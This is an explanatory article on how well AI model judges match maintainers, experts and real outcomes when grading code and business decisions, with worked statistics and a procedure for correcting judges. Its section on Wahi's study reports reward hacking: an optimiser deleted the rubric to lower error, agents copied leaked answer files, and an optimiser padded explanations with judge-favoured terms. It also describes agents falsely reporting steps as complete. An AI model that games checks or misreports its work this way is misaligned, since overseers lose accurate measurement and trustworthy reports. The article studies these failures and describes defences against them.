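Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes go into a project. They know its conventions and will have to work with the changed code, so their decisions are better than test results as a trusted label for maintainability. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two.

Four maintainers from three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed patches). Five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI. They either accepted each one or asked for changes and gave their main reason. METR counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected.

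The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their code, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

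The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for the human patches could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, the published averages would give a gap of about 15 to 29 points, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Maintainability explains only part of the gap. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. They rejected others because the patch didn't fix the issue or broke something else, which better tests could have caught. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more that failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

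The gap also varied by project: 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so the variation could reflect either the projects' standards or the reviewers' own.

METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. These figures aren't a fixed limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the quality problems, and newer models may also do better.

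An earlier and much smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), shows what a rejected patch can lack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other quality problems such as brittle or hard-to-read code. METR estimated that fixing a patch that had passed the tests would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a whole task.

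Checking much of that list requires no prediction. A formatting program can check the layout, and a model judge can detect that a new function has no documentation. The hard part is predicting whether code that meets all these requirements will be awkward to change.

Outside a blinded study, merge decisions also reflect things other than the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists the reasons maintainers gave for marking pull requests as low-quality AI work. Some reasons concern quality, such as code that doesn't build, but others don't, such as a project's ban on AI contributions or a patch simply looking AI-written. A team that uses its past merge decisions as trusted labels should first remove those made for reasons other than quality.

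### How model judges compare with people

People disagree so much about code quality that a model judge must be compared with them carefully. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used 124 Java snippets that nine computer science students had rated for readability. The students' agreement was only 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

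Researchers usually compare a judge with the median of all the human ratings. Because the median smooths out individual quirks, this is an easier test than comparing students with each other. Mistral Large, an older judge, scored 0.28 against the median and so appeared to beat the students, who scored 0.23 against each other. For a fairer comparison, He and colleagues measured each student against the median of the other eight. The students then scored 0.40, while Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.17 and 0.19.

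Two systems that combine several ratings from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did much better, at 0.46 and 0.52. But the one that scored 0.46 fell to −0.04 when rating how well developers had explained the reason for a change, where the human figure was 0.78. Combining ratings may help a model judge readability, but it doesn't make the model a reliable judge in general.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used real choices instead of ratings. Developers had picked one of two model-written pieces of code while working, and 13 judges were tested on predicting which one they picked. The table shows the best judge's score in each setting, where random guessing would score 50%. It counts only pairs where the judge chose the same code after the order was changed.

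| Setting | Best judge | Other people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completing code as the developer types | 68% | 83% |
| Editing code on request | 56% | 67% |
| Answering coding questions in a chat | 67% | 70% |

The human figures come from only 30 pairs per setting and include every pair, so the comparison is rough. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The judges gave too little weight to clarity when assessing code completions and edits. In one example, a developer chose a function that spelled out its starting case, while five of the eight judges that gave a consistent answer preferred a version that left it implicit. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may depend on team conventions, which the judge can't see in a single file.

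Neither study used experienced developers' ratings of a whole project's design. A student who rates one function doesn't see how it fits with the rest of the code, and a developer who picks a completion may only want to get on with their work. The results show that model judges predict these opinions poorly, and the opinions are only loosely related to how much work later changes take.

### A judge too lenient towards tidy code

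*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives a more direct comparison with experts, though a small one. Wahi ran model judges in production for several months, mostly on contracts but also on code. The code judge rated 54 repositories from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. In an early version, its scores differed from the trusted labels by an average of 0.96 points (the mean absolute error).

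Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories and settled their disagreements. Wahi then tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used its scores as the trusted labels for the other 39. Most of the results therefore measure the judge's agreement with another model, which may make the same errors. Wahi acknowledges this.

The judge was too generous to code that looked tidy:

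- A backend service reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash it. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while the human expert gave it 1.
- A part of a user interface kept listening for events after the user had closed it. The judge gave it 4 overall and the human gave it 2.
- A library contained passwords or keys for live systems and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and called the error handling defensive.

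In the last case the judge identified the code that discarded errors but classed it as a safety feature instead of a fault, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not help. A program that scans for passwords and keys would have caught part of the problem without any judgement. The memory and event faults affect how the code runs more than how easy it is to change, but discarded errors also make later debugging much harder.

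Wahi tried to correct the leniency in six rounds. The paper gives exact matches as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Round | Instructions | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | A maximum score for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
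| 5 | A maximum score for code that keeps listening for events | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Rewriting the rubric four times made almost no difference, but having the model give its reasons before its score improved the results with the rubric unchanged. A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so if the score comes first, the reasons can only justify a score it has already given.

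The evidence for this gain is weaker than it looks. Wahi reports a rise of 9.3 percentage points, but this compares round 6 with round 5, the worst round. The rise amounts to five repositories, or three when round 6 is compared with the original rubric, and Wahi ran each round only once. Average error also fell, which supports the gain. Putting the reasons first takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth trying anyway. The failure of the other rounds is weaker evidence about judges in general, since Naik and colleagues got large gains from better prompts when judging proofs.

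Tuning on a small set also gave a misleading result. One prompt matched the human scores on 80% of a 15-repository subset, but matched the labels on only 51.9% of all 54 repositories. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the prompt had adapted to those 15 cases. They were probably the same 15 that the engineers had scored, in which case a model labelled the other 39. The change in labels may then have contributed to the drop, and there were no human scores to show how well the judge did on code it hadn't been tuned on.

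### How deleting the rubric improved the score

Before these six rounds, Wahi let a second model, the optimiser, rewrite the judge's instructions and keep whichever version had the lowest error. At one point the optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any scores, and the software that collected the scores filled in a 3 for everything. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the placeholder.

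For example, suppose experts give four repositories the scores 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives them 4, 4, 4 and 5. The judge's mean absolute error is (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.25. Giving every repository a 3 would produce an error of only (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. Yet the judge picks out the best repository, while the constant score gives no information about any of them. Anyone who measures a judge by mean absolute error should also report the error of a constant score, and count a missing score as a failure.

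Wahi's remedy is to have a program check each proposed change to the instructions, for example to make sure that the output keeps its required format. A model reviewer can't approve a change that the program rejects. The system also measures the results after each change and reverses it if they get worse. Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, most of them on contracts, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had passed the model reviewer and then made the results worse, in one case cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer couldn't predict from reading the new instructions how they would work in practice.

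A faulty test case also served as an accidental safeguard against cheating in the contract tests. The answer key for one of the 47 cases required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest agent would do that, but some runs passed all 47 cases because the agents had found saved results containing the expected answers and copied them. Without access to those files, the same system passed 68.1% of the cases.

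Wahi now plants such impossible cases and calls them canary cases. A perfect score triggers an investigation before anyone trusts the result. For a code judge, a canary could be a well-written library whose recorded score is 1.

Canaries reveal leaked answers but not other kinds of reward hacking. In another contract test, the optimiser learned which terms the judge favoured and told the agent to put them in every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding faults. An agent could also avoid detection by failing the canary on purpose, though Wahi hasn't seen this happen.

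### Making agents build on their own code

Part of this judgement becomes checkable if someone requests later changes to the code and tests the results. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) does this with 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps. In one task, an agent writes an interpreter (a program that runs code) for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language, then upgrades it one version at a time to Lua 5.5.

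Each step starts from the code the agent left behind, so a poor early design can make every later step harder. The agent has two to four hours per step. Hidden tests then check whether the new behaviour works and, in most tasks, whether the old behaviour still does. A run solves a task only if it passes every step.

The researchers ran nine models four times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps, but it solved the whole task in only 18.5% of runs, compared with 17.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, 10.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.4% for Grok 4.7. On 38 of the 69 tasks, no model succeeded. The hardest tasks were version upgrades like the Lua task, where the agent must keep changing the behaviour of a system it has built. Across all models, only 2.9% of runs on these upgrades succeeded.

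A low solve rate doesn't by itself show that the agents' code was hard to maintain. An agent with an independent 56.8% chance of passing each of eight steps would solve the whole task only about 1% of the time (0.568⁸), even if every step started from perfect code. Claude Opus 5.5's solve rate of 18.5% is far higher because the steps it passed were concentrated in certain tasks and runs.

Comparing results on consecutive steps is more informative. Agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Bad code that hampers later work could explain this gap, but so could some tasks being harder throughout or some models being weaker. Many tests also recheck earlier behaviour, so an uncorrected bug can fail one step after another even if the code is well organised.

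Many failures also came too early to blame on accumulated bad design. On average, the models passed only 40.7% of the steps in the first fifth of each task and 27.8% in the last fifth. To separate the effect of the agent's earlier code from the difficulty of the step, the researchers plan to run the same steps starting from a correct reference solution. If agents did much better from there, their own earlier code would be the likely cause of the failures.

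The agents' reports are of little use to a judge. When an agent said that a step was complete and mentioned no problems, the step still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Agents often stopped once their own tests passed, even though those tests could be based on the same misreading of the requirements as the code. A judge should therefore use independent test results as evidence, not the agent's summary.

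The benchmark leaves out much of what makes code maintainable:

- **Structure.** The tests deliberately check almost only what the program does from the outside. An agent that updates all four copies of a rule correctly gets the same credit as one that changes a shared function.
- **Effort.** A step that takes four hours counts the same as one that takes twenty minutes, as long as it passes.
- **Other developers.** The agent always inherits code from itself. Code that one model can extend may still confuse a person or a different model.
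- **Unexpected requests.** The steps follow the real histories of known projects and standards. A company's next request may be nothing like them.

It is also too slow for everyday review, since a single task allows an agent 10 to 60 hours of work.

A team could run a much smaller trial on one important patch. Someone who knows the project's plans writes two or three likely follow-up requests and tests for each. New agents then carry out the requests, some starting from the patch and others from an alternative design. The team compares how many attempts pass, how long they take and how many lines they change. Because the requests and the model are the same, any consistent difference should come from the design. The team needs several attempts per design to tell a real difference from luck.

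The choice of requests can decide the result. In the shop example, the shared function would probably win if the request were to raise the limit to €60. If the request were to give invoices their own limit, the four copies would win, because the developer would have to change only one line.

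## Judging product and business decisions

The delivery example took it for granted that the shop would raise its limit for free delivery from €50 to €60. Whether it should is a business decision. Someone who gives a model judge a memo in favour of the change could be asking any of three things:

| Question | Trusted label | When the label exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the argument sound? | The shop's records and a fresh calculation | Within minutes |
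| Would experts approve it? | Verdicts from experienced retail managers | Within days |
| Would the decision work? | Profit with the higher limit compared with profit without it | Months or years later, if ever |

A memo can be internally consistent and still propose something no experienced manager would try. Managers can also approve a plan that then fails, or reject one that would have worked.

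When someone writes the memo, there is no label for whether the decision will work. Suppose the shop raises the limit in October and earns 4% more over the following year. Part of the rise may be due to a rival closing in November. The shop can't rerun the year with the old limit, so it never learns what it would have earned. Customers who resent the fee may not leave until the year after.

An A/B test helps with the rival and the missing comparison. The shop shows the new limit to a random half of its customers and the old limit to the rest, over the same weeks. But the test can't measure next year's orders, and some decisions, such as whether to enter Italy, can't be tested on a random half of a company's customers.

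People often use an early signal in place of a late outcome, but the signal can be easy to predict and reveal little about that outcome. Because a startup's success can take 7 to 10 years to show, *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) scores 196 startups from the Y Combinator accelerator after about three months. The score uses figures such as revenue for the 11 startups that had disclosed them, and Google mentions for the rest. Ranking the startups by their Google mentions from the previous autumn alone picked out 14 of the top 20. Since most of the scores are based on Google mentions, this result partly shows that startups people were writing about in October were still in the news in March.

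### What experts made of 413 business tasks

Expert approval is easier to collect than outcomes, but it takes a lot of expert time. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 experts write 413 tasks based on cases from their own careers: 141 on product, 113 on business, 85 on marketing and 74 on finance. Each task came with a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements. Six models answered every task, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored five general qualities from 1 to 5, marked each requirement as a hit, partial hit or miss, and ranked the six answers. Grading one task took an expert about five hours, and the whole project took more than 4,000 hours.

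The researchers count a task as solved if the answer averages at least 3 on the general qualities and meets at least 60% of the checklist. Claude Fable 5 did best, solving 56.9% of tasks. Experts also wrote answers to 33 of the tasks. Their answers reached 92.4%, compared with 39.4% for Fable 5 on the same tasks.

Two features of the design probably exaggerate this gap. The experts who wrote the answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. And a task entered the benchmark only if answers by Claude Haiku 4.5 met at most 60% of its checklist on average, as graded by a Gemini model. Task authors made about 30 attempts on average to get a task accepted, which favours requirements that models are unlikely to guess. However, the graders also ranked the expert's answer first 74% of the time, which is harder to attribute to the checklists.

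One published example shows how far two experts can differ. The head of a German grocery chain with €12 billion in revenue wants a one-page memo on whether to expand into Italy. The board wants revenue to grow by 20% in five years and the profit margin to rise from 6% to 7%. The model recommended investing mainly in Germany and trying out 40 leased stores in Italy. The two experts gave it these marks:

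| | Domain knowledge | Reasoning | Actionability | Communication | Local fit | Average | Checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.2 | 2 of 8 |
| Expert 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 of 8 |

The two judges nearly agreed on the checklist, and both thought the reasoning was weak. But one found the memo clear and practical, and the other found it neither.

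Finding some of the memo's faults takes only arithmetic. The chain needs another €2.4 billion in revenue. The memo forecasts growth of 2–3% a year from existing stores and puts this at €1.5–1.9 billion, but over five years it comes to €1.2–1.9 billion. That leaves €0.5–1.2 billion to find. At the chain's average of €6 million per store, the Italian trial would bring in €0.24 billion. In the memo's plan, the rest comes from new stores in the chain's existing markets, but the memo doesn't give their number or cost. A model judge could catch all of this. Competent people can disagree about whether the board should accept slower growth in return for a better margin.

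Across all the tasks, the experts' rankings of the six answers had an average correlation of 0.34 (Kendall's τ). On average, two experts put about 10 of the 15 pairs of answers in the same order, compared with 7.5 expected from guessing. Product tasks had the highest share of requirements that one expert marked as a hit and the other as a miss, and finance tasks had the lowest.

Arnal and colleagues then had a model judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, do the same grading. It agreed with individual experts more than they agreed with each other, whichever way the researchers derived the rankings:

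| Rankings based on | Two experts | Judge and one expert | Judge and the experts' average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct ranking | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Scores for general qualities | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

### Why the judge agreed with experts more than they agreed with each other

The researchers, who all work for the company Sovrano AI, dismiss the judge's higher correlation as an artefact of exaggerated scores. The judge gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54 for general qualities where the experts gave 4.14, and gave Mistral Large, the weakest model, 2.72 where they gave 3.04. (On the checklist it was stricter than the experts with every model, by 1 point for Fable 5 and 11 for Mistral Large.)

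This explanation doesn't work, because Kendall's τ depends only on order. If a judge turns scores of 4.1, 3.8 and 3.0 into 4.9, 3.9 and 2.0, the correlation stays the same. More widely spread scores might produce fewer ties, which could matter a little. But the direct rankings don't use scores, and the judge's lead is just as large there.

A more likely explanation is that the judge is steadier than a single expert. Suppose that experts broadly share a view of which answer in a pair is better, but each expert departs from it 20% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts then agree on

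0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs.

A judge that departs from the shared view only 10% of the time agrees with each expert on

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs.

These rates correspond to correlations of 0.36 and 0.48, close to the real ones. A steadier judge would also put the same models at the top and bottom more often, which would spread out their average scores. The wide spread and the high correlation may therefore have the same cause.

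The judge's rankings may also reflect differences between the models more than differences between particular answers. Based on the published average ranks, a fixed list that always put Fable 5 first and Mistral Large last, regardless of their answers, would have a correlation of roughly 0.4 with an individual expert. That is higher than the correlation between two experts and not far below the judge's. A better test would be whether the judge gives a low rank to a bad answer from a usually strong model.

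So the result favours the judge in one respect, despite the researchers' conclusion. This judge predicts an expert's ranking better than another expert does, which is useful to anyone who wants a cheap forecast of expert approval. But the result covers only one judge, and it doesn't show that the judge makes better business decisions, because the experts' shared view could be wrong.

Expert disagreement limits what such a comparison can show. In the example above, even a judge that always matched the shared view would agree with a single expert on only 80% of pairs. Using the majority verdict of three experts would raise that agreement to about 90%, but grading each task would then take 15 hours of expert time. Adding more experts also won't correct a blind spot they all share.

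*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, left out each of three experts in turn, much as He and colleagues did with the students who rated Java code. On 50 answers, a panel of model judges came closer in all three rounds to the average of the other two experts than the left-out expert did. This test also favours steady scoring, so it can't distinguish good judgement from scores that are merely close to the average.

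Items on which people agree are the most useful for finding a judge's errors, because when two experts give opposite verdicts, even a judge that guesses will agree with one of them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, looked at such items separately for a task with a clearer answer, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Over all items, the judge's agreement with the human majority, corrected for chance, was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among the people themselves. But on items where all the people gave the same label, the judge gave a different one about 11% of the time.

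### OpenAI's grader for professional work

A larger test of professional work gave the opposite result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or building a sales forecast. For 220 of them, experts compared a model's work with a professional's, and each comparison took over an hour. OpenAI's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

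These percentages give partial credit. A grader's verdict counts as 1 if it prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and

agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|.

A grader that called everything a tie would therefore score at least 50%, and 60% if the experts declared ties in a fifth of cases. The five-point gap between the automated grader and the experts is larger than it looks, because the grader got about three quarters of the way from 50% to the experts' level of agreement.

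This grader may have done worse than the EuroExec judge because each comparison sets one model against a professional, so information about which models are usually better is of little use. GPT-5 is also older than DeepSeek v4-Pro, and many of the tasks involve slides, spreadsheets or other files that are hard for a model to inspect. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, for example because it had no internet access.

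The grader matched experts less well on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' tendency to favour their own answers. They don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts. Even the experts' verdicts show only which piece of work they preferred, because nobody used the sales forecast and compared it with actual sales a year later.

### Predicting what will work

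A few researchers have compared models' predictions with real outcomes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) showed a model judge screenshots of both versions from each of 330 A/B tests on commercial websites and asked which had won. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with the results was only 0.14. On the 150 tests with statistically significant results it was 0.11, with a margin of error that includes zero. Plain accuracy would have hidden this weak agreement, because a judge that always chose the new version would have been right on 76% of the decisive tests in the collection.

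A more capable model didn't help. On 159 of the tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.18 and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.21, yet the two models' chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.74. Fifteen experienced practitioners did no better on 50 of the tests. Their agreement was 0.53 with each other and −0.03 with the results. People and models seem to share conventional wisdom about web design. In one case, all 36 of the judge's votes went to a sign-up process that introduced the product gradually, but the plain sign-up form won.

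Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells such a judge, and this makes these negative results more credible. The one positive result is much less certain. When the judge's votes clearly leaned one way, as they did in about half the tests, agreement on the significant results rose to 0.31. A follow-up on 33 unanimous verdicts gave −0.10, but that sample was too small to be conclusive.

Models can also get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) of Spotify used 417 old tests from the website Upworthy, each comparing a headline that was a question with one that wasn't. Questions reduced the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini predicted a reduction of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. The two best methods of correcting the predictions with results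 from other tests raised the predicted reduction to 62–68% of the real effect, and chance could explain the remaining gap.

The correction relies on past tests with real people, so nobody can be sure it holds for a new kind of change. Persson and colleagues conclude that testing on people is "correct by design", while testing on a model is correct "only by assumption". Estimating long-term effects requires a further assumption, because the model has to predict what people do now, and their behaviour now has to predict what they will do later.

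The best evidence in favour of models comes from crowdfunding. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked 20 models to compare 30 Kickstarter technology projects in pairs while they were still raising money, and published the predictions before the results were known. Gemini 2.5 Pro put 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best of three investors with MBA training and 56% for the combined verdicts of 346 managers.

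With only 30 projects, Gemini's lead over the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063 for the difference in rank correlation), especially since Gemini was the best of 20 models. A repeat with 26 other projects gave somewhat lower correlations, though many of the same models did well. A model's general capability didn't reliably predict its performance, since the Claude models ranked near the bottom.

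Kickstarter results are probably easier to predict than A/B tests because the differences are so large. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, while two versions of a web page may differ in sales by a few per cent. The project descriptions also contained much of what backers would see, whereas a screenshot doesn't show who visits a website or why. Every project ran, so every option had a known outcome, but a company that picks one of three plans sees only the outcome of that plan. Csaszar and colleagues note that raising money is only a partial measure of a venture's success.

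Predictions can be much better than chance and still mostly wrong. In *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), 1.9% of startup founders succeeded. The founders DeepSeek-V3 picked succeeded at more than six times that rate, and those picked by leading investment firms at 2.9 times. Six times 1.9% is about 11%, so nearly nine in ten of such a model's picks would fail. That may be good enough for an investor with a hundred small stakes, but not for a company making one large bet.

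*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) describes using model predictions to reduce the number of people an A/B test needs. Even weak predictions can help, but the size of the reduction depends on how well they match what people do. In the standard form of the method, the reduction is at most the square of the correlation between the two, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number of participants by up to a quarter.

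### Dividing up a product choice

Suppose a model writes the shop's memo and recommends the €60 limit. The shop can split the memo into claims and settle each one differently:

| Claim | How to settle it | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last month, 3,000 of 20,000 orders came to between €50 and €60 | A program searches the order records | True |
| A €5 fee on these orders will bring in €15,000 a month | The judge checks the reasoning | True only if every customer still places the same order |
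| The change breaks no promise to customers | The judge reads the shop's published terms | False: loyalty members have free delivery from €50 until the end of the year |
| Few customers will abandon their orders | An A/B test | Unknown before the test |
| Many customers will add something to reach €60 | An A/B test | Unknown before the test |
| The extra profit is worth annoying some customers | The head of the shop decides | No label exists |

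The judge can also calculate how much the decision depends on the untested claims. Say each of the 3,000 orders earns €15 before delivery, and delivery costs the shop €5. At present they earn €10 each, or €30,000 in total. With the fee they would earn €15 each, so 2,000 orders would bring in the same amount. The shop could lose a third of these orders before its monthly profit fell, as long as those customers kept placing their other orders.

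For the A/B test, the shop leaves out loyalty members and shows each limit to half of its other customers for eight weeks. It should compare profit per visitor across all orders. Looking only at orders between €50 and €60 would mislead, because some customers will spend more to avoid the fee and drop out of that group.

Imagine that the higher limit raises profit per visitor by 2%, with an uncertainty range of −1% to 5%, and complaints about delivery double. Another model judge can check the calculation, but it can't decide whether a probable small gain justifies the complaints. That depends on what kind of shop the owners want to run and what else the developers could be doing. The decision should go to someone who has the authority to reverse it and is accountable for the result.

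If the head of the shop goes ahead, it makes sense to keep 5% of customers on the old limit for a year and to write down in advance what would count as failure. For example, the limit could return to €50 if customers on the higher limit place at least 5% fewer repeat orders than those on the old one.

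## Finding counterexamples and correcting the judge with them

The shop's memo on free delivery would have broken a promise to loyalty members. A judge whose rubric covered only profit and customer numbers might have approved it. Few people would think to add "breaks no promises" to a rubric before reading a memo that broke one. A counterexample is a case like this, where the judge's verdict contradicts a trusted label. It can reveal a mistake by the judge or a gap in the standard it applies.

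### Why a written standard is never complete

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine programmers write checks for a model that extracted names, such as company names, from tweets. The programmers had to grade outputs to discover the criteria they needed for grading. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns.

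People can agree on a criterion but mean different things by it. All nine people wanted no hashtags in the output, but one wanted the model to leave out "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to write "Nike" instead. Both got the same program, which looked for the # character and so matched only what the second person wanted.

The researchers call these changes criteria drift, and they doubt that more grading time would end it, because changing the generator can produce new kinds of output. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) suggests that people may partly fit their criteria to the outputs they happen to see. A new criterion therefore needs testing on other outputs before anyone relies on it.

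Rubrics also tend to leave out what to do when criteria conflict. Suppose a rubric for the pool message asks for completeness and brevity. If one draft gives the reason for the closure and the other is shorter because it doesn't, the judge can't use the rubric to choose between them.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open models the score for each criterion, so the models only had to apply the stated rules. The models made no mistakes when the rules determined a winner, but in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts they picked a winner that the rules didn't support. GPT-6.1 Sol, which judged ordinary text, didn't state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Better reading can't fix this, because someone has to decide the trade-off and write it down.

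### From a disagreement to a correction

A team can correct a judge in five steps:

1. Collect the cases in which the judge and the trusted label disagree.
2. Work out whether the judge, the label, the criterion or the material is at fault.
3. Correct that and nothing else.
4. Rerun the old cases to see whether the correction has broken anything.
5. Test the corrected judge on cases that played no part in the correction.

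The second step is easy to skip, because it is tempting to blame the judge every time. The pool message shows how the four causes differ:

| At fault | Example | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | It passes "reopens at 8 am" although the notice in front of it gives 9 am | Change its instructions, show it the case, or use a stronger judge |
| Label | A hurried reviewer marked the same message as correct | Correct the label and recheck that reviewer's other labels |
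| Criterion | The rubric demands "5 pm", so the judge rejects "17:00" | Rewrite the criterion and regrade the cases it affects |
| Material | The judge never saw the notice | Provide the notice |

Human labels are wrong more often than people expect. The guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* describes a judge for the software company Honeycomb that assessed database queries a model had written from plain-language questions. Phillip Carter, the company's expert, marked each query as good or bad and explained why, and the judge's instructions were revised to match. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed on more than 90% of a set in which about half the queries were faulty. Reading the judge's reasons also made Carter realise that he had been inconsistent about some borderline queries.

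*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues at Meta, 2026) automates most of these steps for judges of code changes. A model reads each disagreement and proposes edits to the judge's instructions. Every new reason to reject must come with a new reason to accept, which keeps the judge from drifting towards rejecting everything. The system tunes the instructions on one set of cases, picks the best version on a second and measures it on a third. With test results as the labels, the judge's agreement with them, corrected for chance, rose from 0.36 to 0.60 on 85 new tasks. Changing only the passing mark would have raised it to 0.42 at best. This is a much clearer gain than Wahi got from rewriting a code judge's instructions, though only 13 of the 85 tasks were failures.

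Where there are no tests, the system labels a change by whether developers merged or abandoned it. These labels are less reliable, since developers also abandon good code. A second model, the teacher, gets the same material as the judge, plus the outcome, and sets aside any label it can't explain. It set aside 60% of the changes that developers had abandoned after a review, but only 5.5% of the merged ones.

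The teacher has a serious weakness in catching bad changes labelled as successes. When the researchers deliberately flipped some labels, it set aside 13 of 24 good changes mislabelled as failures, but kept 19 of 22 bad changes mislabelled as successes. Bad code that looks good can therefore stay in the set as an example of what to accept.

The teacher can also reveal when the judge lacks material it needs. In one test the judge no longer saw the developers' own solution, and the teacher couldn't explain 12 of 13 failures from what remained. Two teams of engineers, given the same material, reviewed 25 failures that the teacher had set aside. One team recognised only two as incorrect, and the other only three. Rewriting such a judge's instructions would hardly help, because it needs better inputs.

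A judge can also need correcting when its verdict is right but its reason is wrong. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix used judges to screen one-sentence explanations of why a viewer might like a film. When a judge rejects an explanation, the generator receives the judge's reason as an instruction for the next draft, so a wrong reason leads to a bad revision.

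When the judge and the human raters both rejected a sentence, the Netflix team compared their reasons and treated a mismatch as an error. On two of three criteria, this caught more bad sentences than correcting verdicts alone, though on one of those two the judge also rejected more good sentences. The third criterion left little room for improvement.

Rerunning old cases can also show whether the judge itself has changed. The company that provides a judge model may update it without notice, so a fall in scores could mean that the work is worse or that the judge is different. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. Since those items never change, only a change in the judge can move their scores.

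But a judge doesn't have to keep passing every old case. Meta's team recalibrated a judge after the agent it graded had changed. Agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 current code changes, but fell from 0.50 to −0.02 on 16 changes from older workflows. The samples are tiny, but it would have made little sense to reject the new judge over work that the agent now rarely produces. Before rerunning an old case, someone should check whether it could still occur.

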